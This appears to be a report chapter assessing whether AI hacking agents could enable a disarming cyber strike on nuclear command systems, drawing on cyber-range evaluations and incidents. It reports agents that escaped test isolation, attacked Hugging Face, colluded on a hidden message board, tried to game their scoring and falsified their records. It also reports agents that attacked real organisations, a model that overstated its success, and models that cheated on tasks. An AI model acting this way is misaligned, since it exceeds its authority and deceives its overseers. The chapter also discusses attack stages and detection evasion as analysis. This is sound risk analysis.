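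Other parts of the modernisation may leave systems with more in common. Much American equipment is decades old, and a system built up piecemeal has some accidental variety. Participants in the workshop behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) called much of the military's infrastructure extremely outdated. The replacements will rely more on internet-like networks and digital services, which Cortino and Murphy say may be unproven in some wartime conditions. The Pentagon also wants to use commercial systems. New equipment may well be more secure than old, but if one product is used in many places, an attacker can use each flaw in it against more systems. Defenders can avoid this by deliberately buying dissimilar systems, but Lindsay warns that making them work together is hard.

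### Seven stages from a flaw to a lasting effect

An attacker who found a flaw in a shared component would still have most of the work to do. The stages of an operation overlap in practice, and it can fail at any of them.

| Stage | What the attacker needs | What this mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target | A map of the system, and an idea of how its crews would work around a failure | Espionage |
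| Vulnerability | A flaw in equipment that the target really uses | Software skill, plus espionage if the equipment is secret |
| Exploit | Code that uses the flaw reliably | Software skill, plus a realistic copy to test it on |
| Access | A foothold that can reach the right machine | Software skill on connected networks; physical reach, suppliers or human agents on isolated ones |
| Timing | Effects that begin together at the planned moment | Contact with the foothold, and luck that no one has removed it |
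| Duration | Effects that last as long as the plan requires | The defenders' backups, and luck |
| Confirmation | Evidence of success before the missiles fly | Espionage |

AI helps most directly with finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, and gaining access when the target is connected to something the attacker can reach. It is less obvious how AI would get a copy of a secret radio, or learn what a submarine captain does after a day without messages. Lindsay thinks an attacker would need to understand people and routines as well as machines, and to rehearse well enough to satisfy its own commanders. He considers the whole task difficult even for agencies as experienced as the NSA and the CIA.

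How long the effect must last depends on the target. Blinding early-warning systems for half an hour might be enough to prevent a launch on warning. To prevent retaliation altogether, the attacker would have to keep the surviving weapons from being launched until it had destroyed them, and a submarine can stay at sea for weeks. Physical sabotage of a building's power or cooling may work but not last. Schneider points out that such facilities should have generators or manual alternatives, so an attacker would have only a short time to exploit the failure.

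War shortens the time in which an intruder can use its access, because bombs destroy some of the machines it has learned to control and the defender switches to equipment and procedures held in reserve. Lindsay calls this a closing window of cyber effects, and worries that it would press an attacker to strike before its advantage disappeared. The attacker would then have a reason to rush when it should be checking whether the operation has worked.

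Confirming that the attack has worked may be the hardest part. An attacker who has broken into an isolated network cannot easily get information back out, and a test that visibly blocked an order would reveal the intrusion. Silence is also ambiguous, because a missile crew that transmits nothing may have lost contact with its commanders or may be under orders to stay quiet.

### What attackers have actually disabled

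No publicly known cyber attack has disabled an operational nuclear command system. The closest cases involve a nuclear fuel plant, missile tests and conventional forces, and people outside government can verify much more about some of them than others.

Stuxnet is the best documented case. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, roughly a tenth of those installed, over a period of months. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Lindsay recounts that the years of preparation for the attack included reconnaissance before the software interfered with any valves or rotors. The operation passed most of the seven stages against a physically isolated target, which shows that isolation is not a complete defence. But the target was a factory, and the saboteurs could work slowly. Breakdowns spread over months can look like bad manufacturing. A disarming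 strike would need many failures within minutes of each other, too close together to look accidental.

The North Korean case is much weaker. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, and that a large share of its test launches had since failed. Lindsay says only that the United States "may have" conducted such operations. New missiles often fail without sabotage, and sceptics attributed these failures to ordinary engineering problems. No public evidence establishes what, if anything, the attacks disabled, or for how long. North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles later in 2017, so any effect on the programme as a whole was temporary.

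The attack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022 looks more like part of a war plan. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers whom Western governments later identified as Russian disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to a Viasat satellite, though the satellite itself kept working. Some customers lost service for weeks because the company had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems. Thousands of German wind turbines also lost their remote monitoring. How long the hackers had prepared is not publicly known.

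This attack had the timing and duration that a disarming strike would need, and it shows how much damage one intrusion can do when many identical devices depend on the same management network. But Ukraine's armed forces had other ways to communicate and kept fighting. The effects in Germany suggest another risk: an attacker that cannot confine the damage to the target country might disable something belonging to a third nuclear power.

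After American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said publicly that Cyber Command had supported the strike. Anonymous officials quoted in The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* said that hackers, guided by intelligence from the National Security Agency, had hit a single node in a connected military network, which helped to keep Iran from firing missiles at the aircraft. This was easier than breaking into systems at the fortified sites themselves. The node is an example of the weak hub that Schneider describes. The officials did not say how long the disruption lasted or how long it took to prepare, but it did not need to last long, because the aircraft hit all three sites in under half an hour.

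On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. U.S. Cyber Command has confirmed that it contributed "cyber effects and intelligence" to the mission, and Donald Trump credited "a certain expertise we have" with turning off most of the city's lights. According to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*, unnamed officials told *The New York Times* that hackers had cut the power and disrupted air-defence radars. Power returned to most of the city within minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was seized had none for up to three days.

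It is not clear how much of this was hacking. Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos of serious physical damage to at least three substations, which might explain the longer outages. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) adds that Venezuela's grid is exceptionally fragile. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), concludes that the raid succeeded despite "fundamental ambiguity" about what the cyber operations delivered. The raid followed months of military build-up, but no official has said how much of that time the hackers needed.

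The largest of these operations was the American and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* quotes Caine's claim that space and cyber operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively". This comes closer than any earlier official statement to describing an attack on a state's command system. But Caine was speaking for one of the attackers, two days into the war, and he did not separate hacking from jamming or other action in space.

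The fullest account of the preparation covers Israel's part. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, whose sources said that Israel had spent years building intelligence on Tehran and was watching nearly all of the city's traffic cameras. The cameras and hacked phone networks helped to confirm that Khamenei was meeting senior officials that morning. Another operation disrupted mobile phones near his compound so that his guards could not receive a warning. The feeds became less useful once bombs fell, because people abandoned their routines and went to bunkers. About four hours into the attack, the Iranian government shut down the country's internet. Uren doubts that this was only a response to hacking, because the regime does the same during protests, but he suspects that a very successful cyber campaign will often provoke such measures.

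The sources differ on how long the advantage lasted. Uren thinks it was useful for only a few hours. According to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, Caine described a continuous layering of effects over the first 57 hours. Both could be right, since Uren is mainly discussing the surprise attack and Caine was describing support for a bombing campaign. By the end of those 57 hours, it would be hard to tell whether a silent Iranian radar had been hacked, jammed or bombed.

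The senator who opened the Senate Armed Services Committee's April 2026 hearing said that all three operations had combined cyber effects with the rest of the force. The operations are good evidence that the United States can time cyber effects to a military strike, but the attackers could tolerate partial failure. If some Iranian radars had kept working, the aircraft might have turned back or taken losses, but no American city would have been at risk. Erica Lonergan regards both the 2025 strike and the Caracas raid as close to ideal uses of hacking in support of conventional forces, but she told The Record that she would not generalise from them to a conflict with an adversary like China.

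## What AI systems can do in attacks on networks

AI systems can now find vulnerabilities, write exploits and use them to gain access with little or no human help, at least in tests. These are three of the seven stages of a cyber operation. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. The evidence is strongest for finding vulnerabilities and gets weaker as tasks come closer to what a disarming strike would need, which is secret access to many guarded networks at once.

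### Finding flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected partners. It wanted them to repair important software before others had similar models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of testing in which many copies of the model searched open-source software, whose code anyone can read. These copies found thousands of vulnerabilities that the model rated high or critical in severity.

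Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest that the team could discuss had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Finding it took about a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Outsiders could check little of this at first, because Anthropic kept the details of unfixed flaws secret and software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Anthropic hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. That is a high rate of agreement, but Anthropic was paying the reviewers and the sample was a small part of the total. Maintainers also confirmed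 a few flaws by fixing them, including in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers had already tested about as thoroughly as any software in the world.

Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Mythos Preview was only one of the models doing this work, so these figures do not confirm Anthropic's count, but they make it easier to believe. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks using such flaws.

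This ability would be most useful against a nuclear command system that contains commercial or open-source products, because an attacker can obtain copies of those and search them for as long as necessary. Carlini and colleagues also had some success with programs whose source code is secret, but they had copies of the programs. An attacker would first have to steal a copy of any custom military software.

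### Writing exploits

Turning a flaw into a working exploit usually takes more skill than finding it. Carlini and colleagues tested this skill on flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, all of which developers had fixed in the next version. In several hundred attempts, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits. Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partway to another 29. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, it took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which the earlier models had not done once.

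The model also let people without the skill to write exploits obtain them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. The model sometimes failed, as when it found a serious flaw in software that keeps customers apart on shared servers but could not write a working exploit for it. Still, Anthropic worried more about its ability to write exploits than about its ability to find flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Mythos Preview could both write the components of an attack and join them into a complete one.

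AISI's tests came closest to an independent check, since AISI set and ran the exercises itself. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which require a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could solve any tasks at that level before April 2025.

High scores on older flaws can mislead. The technology site noze reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the OpenAI model of that name scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. One possible reason for such gaps, raised earlier by Carlini and colleagues, is that a model may have seen the solution to an old flaw during training. The newer flaws might also be harder.

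How much a figure like 39% matters depends on whether the attacker can rehearse. An attacker with an accurate copy of the target can keep trying until something works, and each failure uses only computing time. Otherwise, the first attempt takes place on the real system, where a failed exploit might crash a machine and prompt someone to investigate.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

An attack on an organisation usually involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI tests whether models can carry out such attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Its first widely reported range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed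 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which The Decoder describes as a simulated industrial control system. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result doesn't show how well it could attack the industrial part. A month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and raised the model's score on The Last Ones to 6 of 10, according to an AISI post quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

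AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no weak route left by its designers for the models to find. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The network has separate sections for office work, management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no further guidance.

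AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

| Range | Model | Results reported | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
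| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives run times and costs from AISI's technical report. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. A fault in AISI's equipment, unrelated to the model, cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of all took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These sums are trivial to a state, so cost is practically no obstacle to a government attacker in this part of the work.

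AISI had expected the range to last much longer. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" it the first time AISI tested them, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which it had seen on its earlier ranges. The NCSC responded with the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

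The result also supports OpenAI's assessment of the two models. OpenAI rates a model's cyber skill as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can do either of two things. The first is to develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal. The Zero Energy runs are evidence mainly for the second.

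### What the ranges left out

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. This matters much less for assessing the risk of a disarming strike than for judging what the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra, because a state planning such a strike would use a model without safeguards, whether it had built, stolen or commandeered it.

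The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody monitoring or responding to alerts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test therefore provides no evidence on whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage in a live network. This limitation is even greater in The Last Ones, because AISI did not penalise models for actions that would have set off alarms.

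Because of a configuration error, the models could also reach protected internal services from the beginning, although they had no passwords. AISI treats this as equivalent to starting with a foothold that someone else has already gained. The runs therefore tested the models' ability to move through a network more than their ability to break into one. AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately in the next version.

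Some other differences from real networks made the range easier to attack, and some may have made it harder. AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest updates. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so an attacker had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. AISI describes the results as a lower bound, because more computing time, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved them.

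Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reached a more restrained conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% success on simulated network attacks and could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. AISI and Irregular probably mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's model had an accidental head start, but Irregular's finding is still a reason for caution about the Zero Energy result. The twelve successes in twelve runs also came from a single network, and a nuclear state's networks may not resemble it.

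Of the seven stages, these ranges cover finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit and part of gaining access. They do not test whether an intruder can start an effect at a planned time, make it last or confirm that it worked.

### Machinery and cheaper models

Tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen come somewhat closer to producing physical effects. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend 2026) reports that the firm ran AI models in an isolated laboratory with the kind of industrial control equipment that runs factories and utilities. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case they went from a compromised device at the edge of the network to its industrial part in just over 16 minutes.

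This is relevant to the power and cooling systems that a command centre depends on, although backups would limit the effect of an attack. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. The speed is still notable, because no model had completed AISI's Cooling Tower until May.

Claude Mythos was the only one of 18 models to finish another Booz Allen test, which took place on a live network. The firm then closed the gap between the models by adding a cheap piece of software that organises a model's work, as Constantin reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026). A ranking of models without such software may therefore be a poor guide to who can attack whom. A state without access to the best American model might get much of the same ability from a weaker one with good engineering.

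### Many networks at once

The ability to break into many networks at once would matter most in a disarming strike, but it is the ability researchers have tested the least. An attacker who needs access to twenty networks has traditionally needed twenty teams, or one team and a lot of time. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, might remove that limit because their operator can run as many copies as it can afford.

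The first detailed public account of hackers using AI to automate attacks on networks came from Anthropic in November 2025. The company said that hackers whom it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It said Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

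The hackers got into only a small number of their targets. That can be enough for espionage, since a spy can use whatever the successful break-ins yield, but a disarming strike needs access to particular networks, and perhaps to every one of them. Claude also sometimes overstated its success, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. An intelligence officer can catch such errors later by checking the stolen files. A leader about to launch missiles would have no such check on an agent's report that it had silenced a command post, and would have to decide whether to believe it.

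Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to verify its account. Anthropic detected the campaign because the hackers were using its service. A government that ran a model on its own computers would avoid this kind of detection.

Similar attacks have since become more common, but those seen in Britain are not sophisticated. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September 2026. Attackers became faster and more persistent by combining free hacking software with cheap models. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), and the tools gave them only capabilities that a typical attacker could already obtain. These campaigns show that AI makes it cheaper to attack many badly protected networks,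 but they provide little evidence about well-guarded ones.

The largest known case of AI agents working together in an attack was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exploit-writing tasks, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

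OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. While looking for a way to cheat, some discovered that they could leave messages for each other on a shared system. About 1,200 agents joined this unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

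The agents organised themselves. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, reasoning that it should delegate instead of trying to handle everything itself. The agents it assigned work to passed parts of it on to others. They developed conventions for claiming a job, vetoing an idea or telling the group to stop. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Together they reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

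Nobody designed the organisation or trained these agents to run it, and it appeared within days. A military planner might find this encouraging, since a state that deliberately built such a team would presumably do better. But most of the agents' effort rested on a false belief. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answer that would earn them a passing score. They did not use it because they thought the scoring system would read the records of their work and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not actually built.

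AI agents that run on the same few models and share their conclusions can all make the same mistake about a rival's network, which is a common-cause failure on the attacker's side. Twenty teams of people might each form a different picture of the network, and some would be right. Adding more agents may therefore increase the attacker's confidence without making its picture of the network more accurate.

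The investigation had limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long agent records, so they relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published version, though the investigators say this lost nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The broad picture is well supported, but figures such as 700 are estimates.

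### Agents that exceed their instructions

The agents attacked Hugging Face despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks. Other tests have produced similar behaviour on a smaller scale. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

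AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what was happening.

In the cases Anthropic investigated, the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An agent inside a foreign military network might also have a false description of its surroundings, because its operators' map of the network would contain errors. The agent would have to notice those errors before doing anything irreversible.

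Agents like these are probably a poor fit for a campaign that must stay hidden for months. Attacking the wrong company is a nuisance in an ordinary criminal campaign, but an agent that strays from a nuclear rival's supply database into a warning system could reveal the whole operation. The rival might then take the intrusion for the start of an attack.

If each of 20 agents independently had the same chance of overstepping as the agents in AISI's challenge (10 in 122, or about 8%), the chance that none would overstep would be about 18%. This is only a rough illustration, since the rate comes from a single challenge whose conditions may have encouraged overstepping, and some oversteps would go unnoticed.

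A state's AI agents may well behave better than those in evaluations. Evaluators deliberately create permissive conditions and usually give a model no reason to avoid detection. An intelligence agency could train its agents to be cautious, limit which machines they can contact and discard agents that stray from their task. It would also penalise actions likely to be detected, which AISI's early test ranges did not. Human hackers exceed their orders too, and agencies have learned to supervise them.

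But supervision depends on accurate records, and some agents in the Hugging Face case worked on falsifying theirs. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, all of it small in scale. An agent that can falsify its records might hide better from the rival's defenders. It might also hide its mistakes from its own commanders, who would then believe an operation was still secret after it had been exposed.

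A cautious state could require a person to approve every important step. That might work with enough people, but the number of networks the state could attack would again depend on its supply of skilled staff, the limit that AI was supposed to remove.

### Staying hidden in twenty networks

Even if AI agents obeyed perfectly, the risk of discovery would grow with the number of networks they had to stay hidden in. Suppose an attacker has access to 20 networks, and the defenders of each have a 1% chance of discovering it each month. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published such rates for military networks. The attacker would have about an 89% chance (0.99^12) of staying hidden in one network for a year, but only about a 9% chance (0.99^240) of staying hidden in all 20.

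The table shows how the chance of remaining hidden everywhere changes with other assumptions.

| Monthly chance of discovery in each network | 4 networks for a year | 20 networks for a month | 20 networks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 98% | 79% |
| 1% | 62% | 82% | 9% |
| 5% | 9% | 36% | Practically zero |

To have a 90% chance of staying hidden in all 20 networks for a year, the attacker would need to keep the monthly risk of detection in each one to about 1 in 2,300.

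The calculation assumes that discoveries are independent. If the attacker used the same tools everywhere, a defender who recognised them in one network might find them in all the others within days. In the extreme case, where the 20 footholds are either all found or all stay hidden, the chance of staying hidden for a year goes back up to 89%, but a single discovery ends the operation. An attacker could avoid this by using different tools in each network, which AI would make easier, but each tool would give the defenders another chance to notice something.

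It also matters whether the attacker needs every foothold. If discoveries are independent, the attacker would still hold about 18 of the 20 on average after a year, and would have a 98% chance of holding at least 15. But there would also be a 91% chance that the target had found at least one and started searching for others, so a plan that could tolerate a few losses may be less safe than the first two figures suggest.

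Hackers can keep secret access to a network for years. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had remained in some infrastructure networks for at least five years. But defenders eventually found them, and infrastructure companies guard their networks less closely than a nuclear command does.

There is little evidence so far that AI makes intruders harder to find. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking simulated networks and much better at finding and exploiting flaws, scoring 100% compared with 85%. On evasion tasks it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. These scores depend on how hard Irregular made the tasks, so 52% is not the chance of going undetected in a real network. The results do suggest that AI's ability to break in has recently been improving faster than its ability to stay unnoticed.

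Speed may help the attacker more. If agents could break into all 20 networks in the last month before a strike, the attacker would avoid eleven months of exposure, and its chance of staying hidden would rise from 9% to 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy makes such a late start more plausible than it was for human teams.

But breaking in could also alert someone. If each of the 20 break-ins had a 2% chance of doing so, the attacker would have a 67% chance of getting into every network unnoticed, and about a 55% chance of then staying hidden in all of them for the month. That would be much better than 9%, but still well below the 83% that the whole strike needed in the milder crisis, and the strike would need more than secrecy to succeed.

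Starting late also requires a network that the attacker can reach from outside. To get into an isolated network, the attacker might have to work through a supplier or a human agent, and establish access long before anyone knew whether there would be a crisis. Those footholds would remain exposed for that whole time, however quickly an AI system could have exploited them.

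## Whether success in tests would carry over to a nuclear command system

The best AI systems now break into test networks reliably and cheaply. A leader considering a disarming strike would be relying on them to break into a different network, one his side has never been able to try them on. How much the test results should reassure him depends on how closely the test resembled the target and whether he can trust the reports he gets.

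### Defences, discovery and rehearsal

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking a nuclear command system would probably stay hard even with powerful AI, for three reasons. Nuclear states guard these networks about as well as anything they own, and give them backups. The attacker would probably need lasting access, which the defender might detect. And the attacker cannot test its malware on the real target.

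He expects nuclear states to use AI for defence as well, and regards it as an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Lindsay wrote in 2019 that the balance was starting to look better for defenders of complex, valuable targets, but that was years before AI models could carry out whole attacks, so it is weak evidence about the balance today. The Zero Energy test doesn't settle the question either, because nobody was defending the network.

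Attackers risk discovery long before they attack, because most cyber attacks depend on access prepared in advance, as *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes. According to Lindsay, they must also stay in contact with their foothold to monitor it and send new instructions, while other spies look for signs that someone has noticed. Each contact gives the defender another chance to detect the intrusion.

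AI might reduce the need for attackers to stay in contact with their agents inside a target system. An essay in Foreign Affairs predicts that autonomous agents could soon lie dormant in important systems for long periods and then act without human support, which would make them much harder to detect. The essay's example is the mass deletion of data across an economy, where an attacker could lose many agents and still do great harm. If an agent inside a nuclear command system never contacted its owner, it could not report that the defender had replaced half the equipment around it, and the attacker would no longer know whether its plan still worked.

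An attacker has to rehearse on a model made of software or copied equipment, because a trial on the rival's real network might look like the beginning of a first strike. Winter-Levy points out that such a model is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the network, which the rival's secrecy limits. He also doubts that armed forces could exploit a sudden technical advance immediately, since they would first have to test it, revise their doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps with no room for error.

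### Retaliation without an order

Even an attacker that silenced the whole command system might face retaliation, because some states have prepared for exactly that.

Each new British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, which is kept in a safe on board. According to Lalwani, a commander opens it only after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and it may contain an order to retaliate. The other options reportedly include holding fire, using the commander's own judgement and joining an ally's navy. The checks a commander makes first are secret, but reportedly include listening for BBC Radio 4. The navy destroys the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, and the public has never learned what they said. British crews can also fire their missiles without a code from shore.

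No hacker can read or alter a letter of orders in a submarine's safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker thinks there is a 30% chance that the letter orders retaliation. If the submarine survives, cutting every link to it gives the attacker at most a 70% chance of escaping its missiles, however good the hacking is. The attacker would still gain some time, since a commander might wait days before opening the letter.

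Russia has a more elaborate arrangement called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Winter-Levy described it as a Cold War system designed to trigger retaliation automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the national command. Former Soviet officers have said that people kept a role. By their accounts, leaders had to switch the system on during a crisis. If its sensors then registered nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the General Staff, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the remaining missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Its present condition and degree of automation are secret.

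Unlike a letter in a safe, Perimeter depends on sensors and radio links, so an attacker could in principle disable it. But tampering with it would be dangerous. By these accounts, it responds to explosions on Russian soil and loss of contact with Moscow, and a disarming strike combined with a successful cyber attack would produce both.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automating launches with AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If states automated launches, an attacker would gain less by cutting leaders off from their weapons, although the added software would give the attacker a new target. The attacker also has to allow for fallbacks it doesn't know about. Britain and Russia have let some information about their fallbacks become public, which helps deterrence, but no state has to reveal all its arrangements.

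### What twelve successes show

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its completed runs on Zero Energy. At 95% confidence, this supports only a success rate above about 78%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed in all twelve runs by luck about 5% of the time (0.78^12 is about 0.05).

The true rate on that network is probably higher. If every possible rate seemed equally likely before the tests, the best estimate after twelve successes in twelve runs would be 13/14, or about 93%. But twelve runs are too few to distinguish a model that works 90% of the time from one that works 99% of the time, a crucial difference to a leader who needs near-certainty. The 90% model would succeed in all twelve runs 28% of the time.

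| Successes in a row, with no failures | Lowest success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

If one run failed, an attacker who wanted to show a 99% success rate would need 473 runs instead of 299.

These numbers would be only a small obstacle for a government. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so a government could buy 299 runs for about $50,000 and finish them in a few days by running them in parallel.

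All twelve runs attacked the same network, Zero Energy, so they measure how often the model can break into that network. They count as only one trial for estimating how many networks of that general kind the model can break into, and one success in one trial supports a rate of only 5%. Even that estimate assumes that the target is another network of the same kind, which a nuclear command system is not.

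The result also depends on what the testers count as success. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of task, judged by how long it takes a person, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers the measurement especially uncertain. A military tester could face a similar problem if the score depends on silencing a simulated radio link, because an agent might get full marks by switching off the simulation.

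Tests can also overstate the abilities of AI systems for more ordinary reasons. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. They gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, which require gathering context and using tools. The best two models scored 65% on average. None of the tasks involved hacking, so the score can't be applied to it, but anyone attacking an unfamiliar network would also have difficulty gathering context.

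### Better replicas

An optimist about AI could reasonably answer much of this by arguing that the attacker could test its attacks on a detailed replica of the rival's command system instead of relying on a British test range. AI agents could build the replica from everything the attacker's spies have stolen and attack it thousands of times. They could look for several routes to each effect, so the plan would survive if one closed. They could also build hundreds of replicas that differ wherever the intelligence is uncertain, and keep only the attacks that work on all of them.

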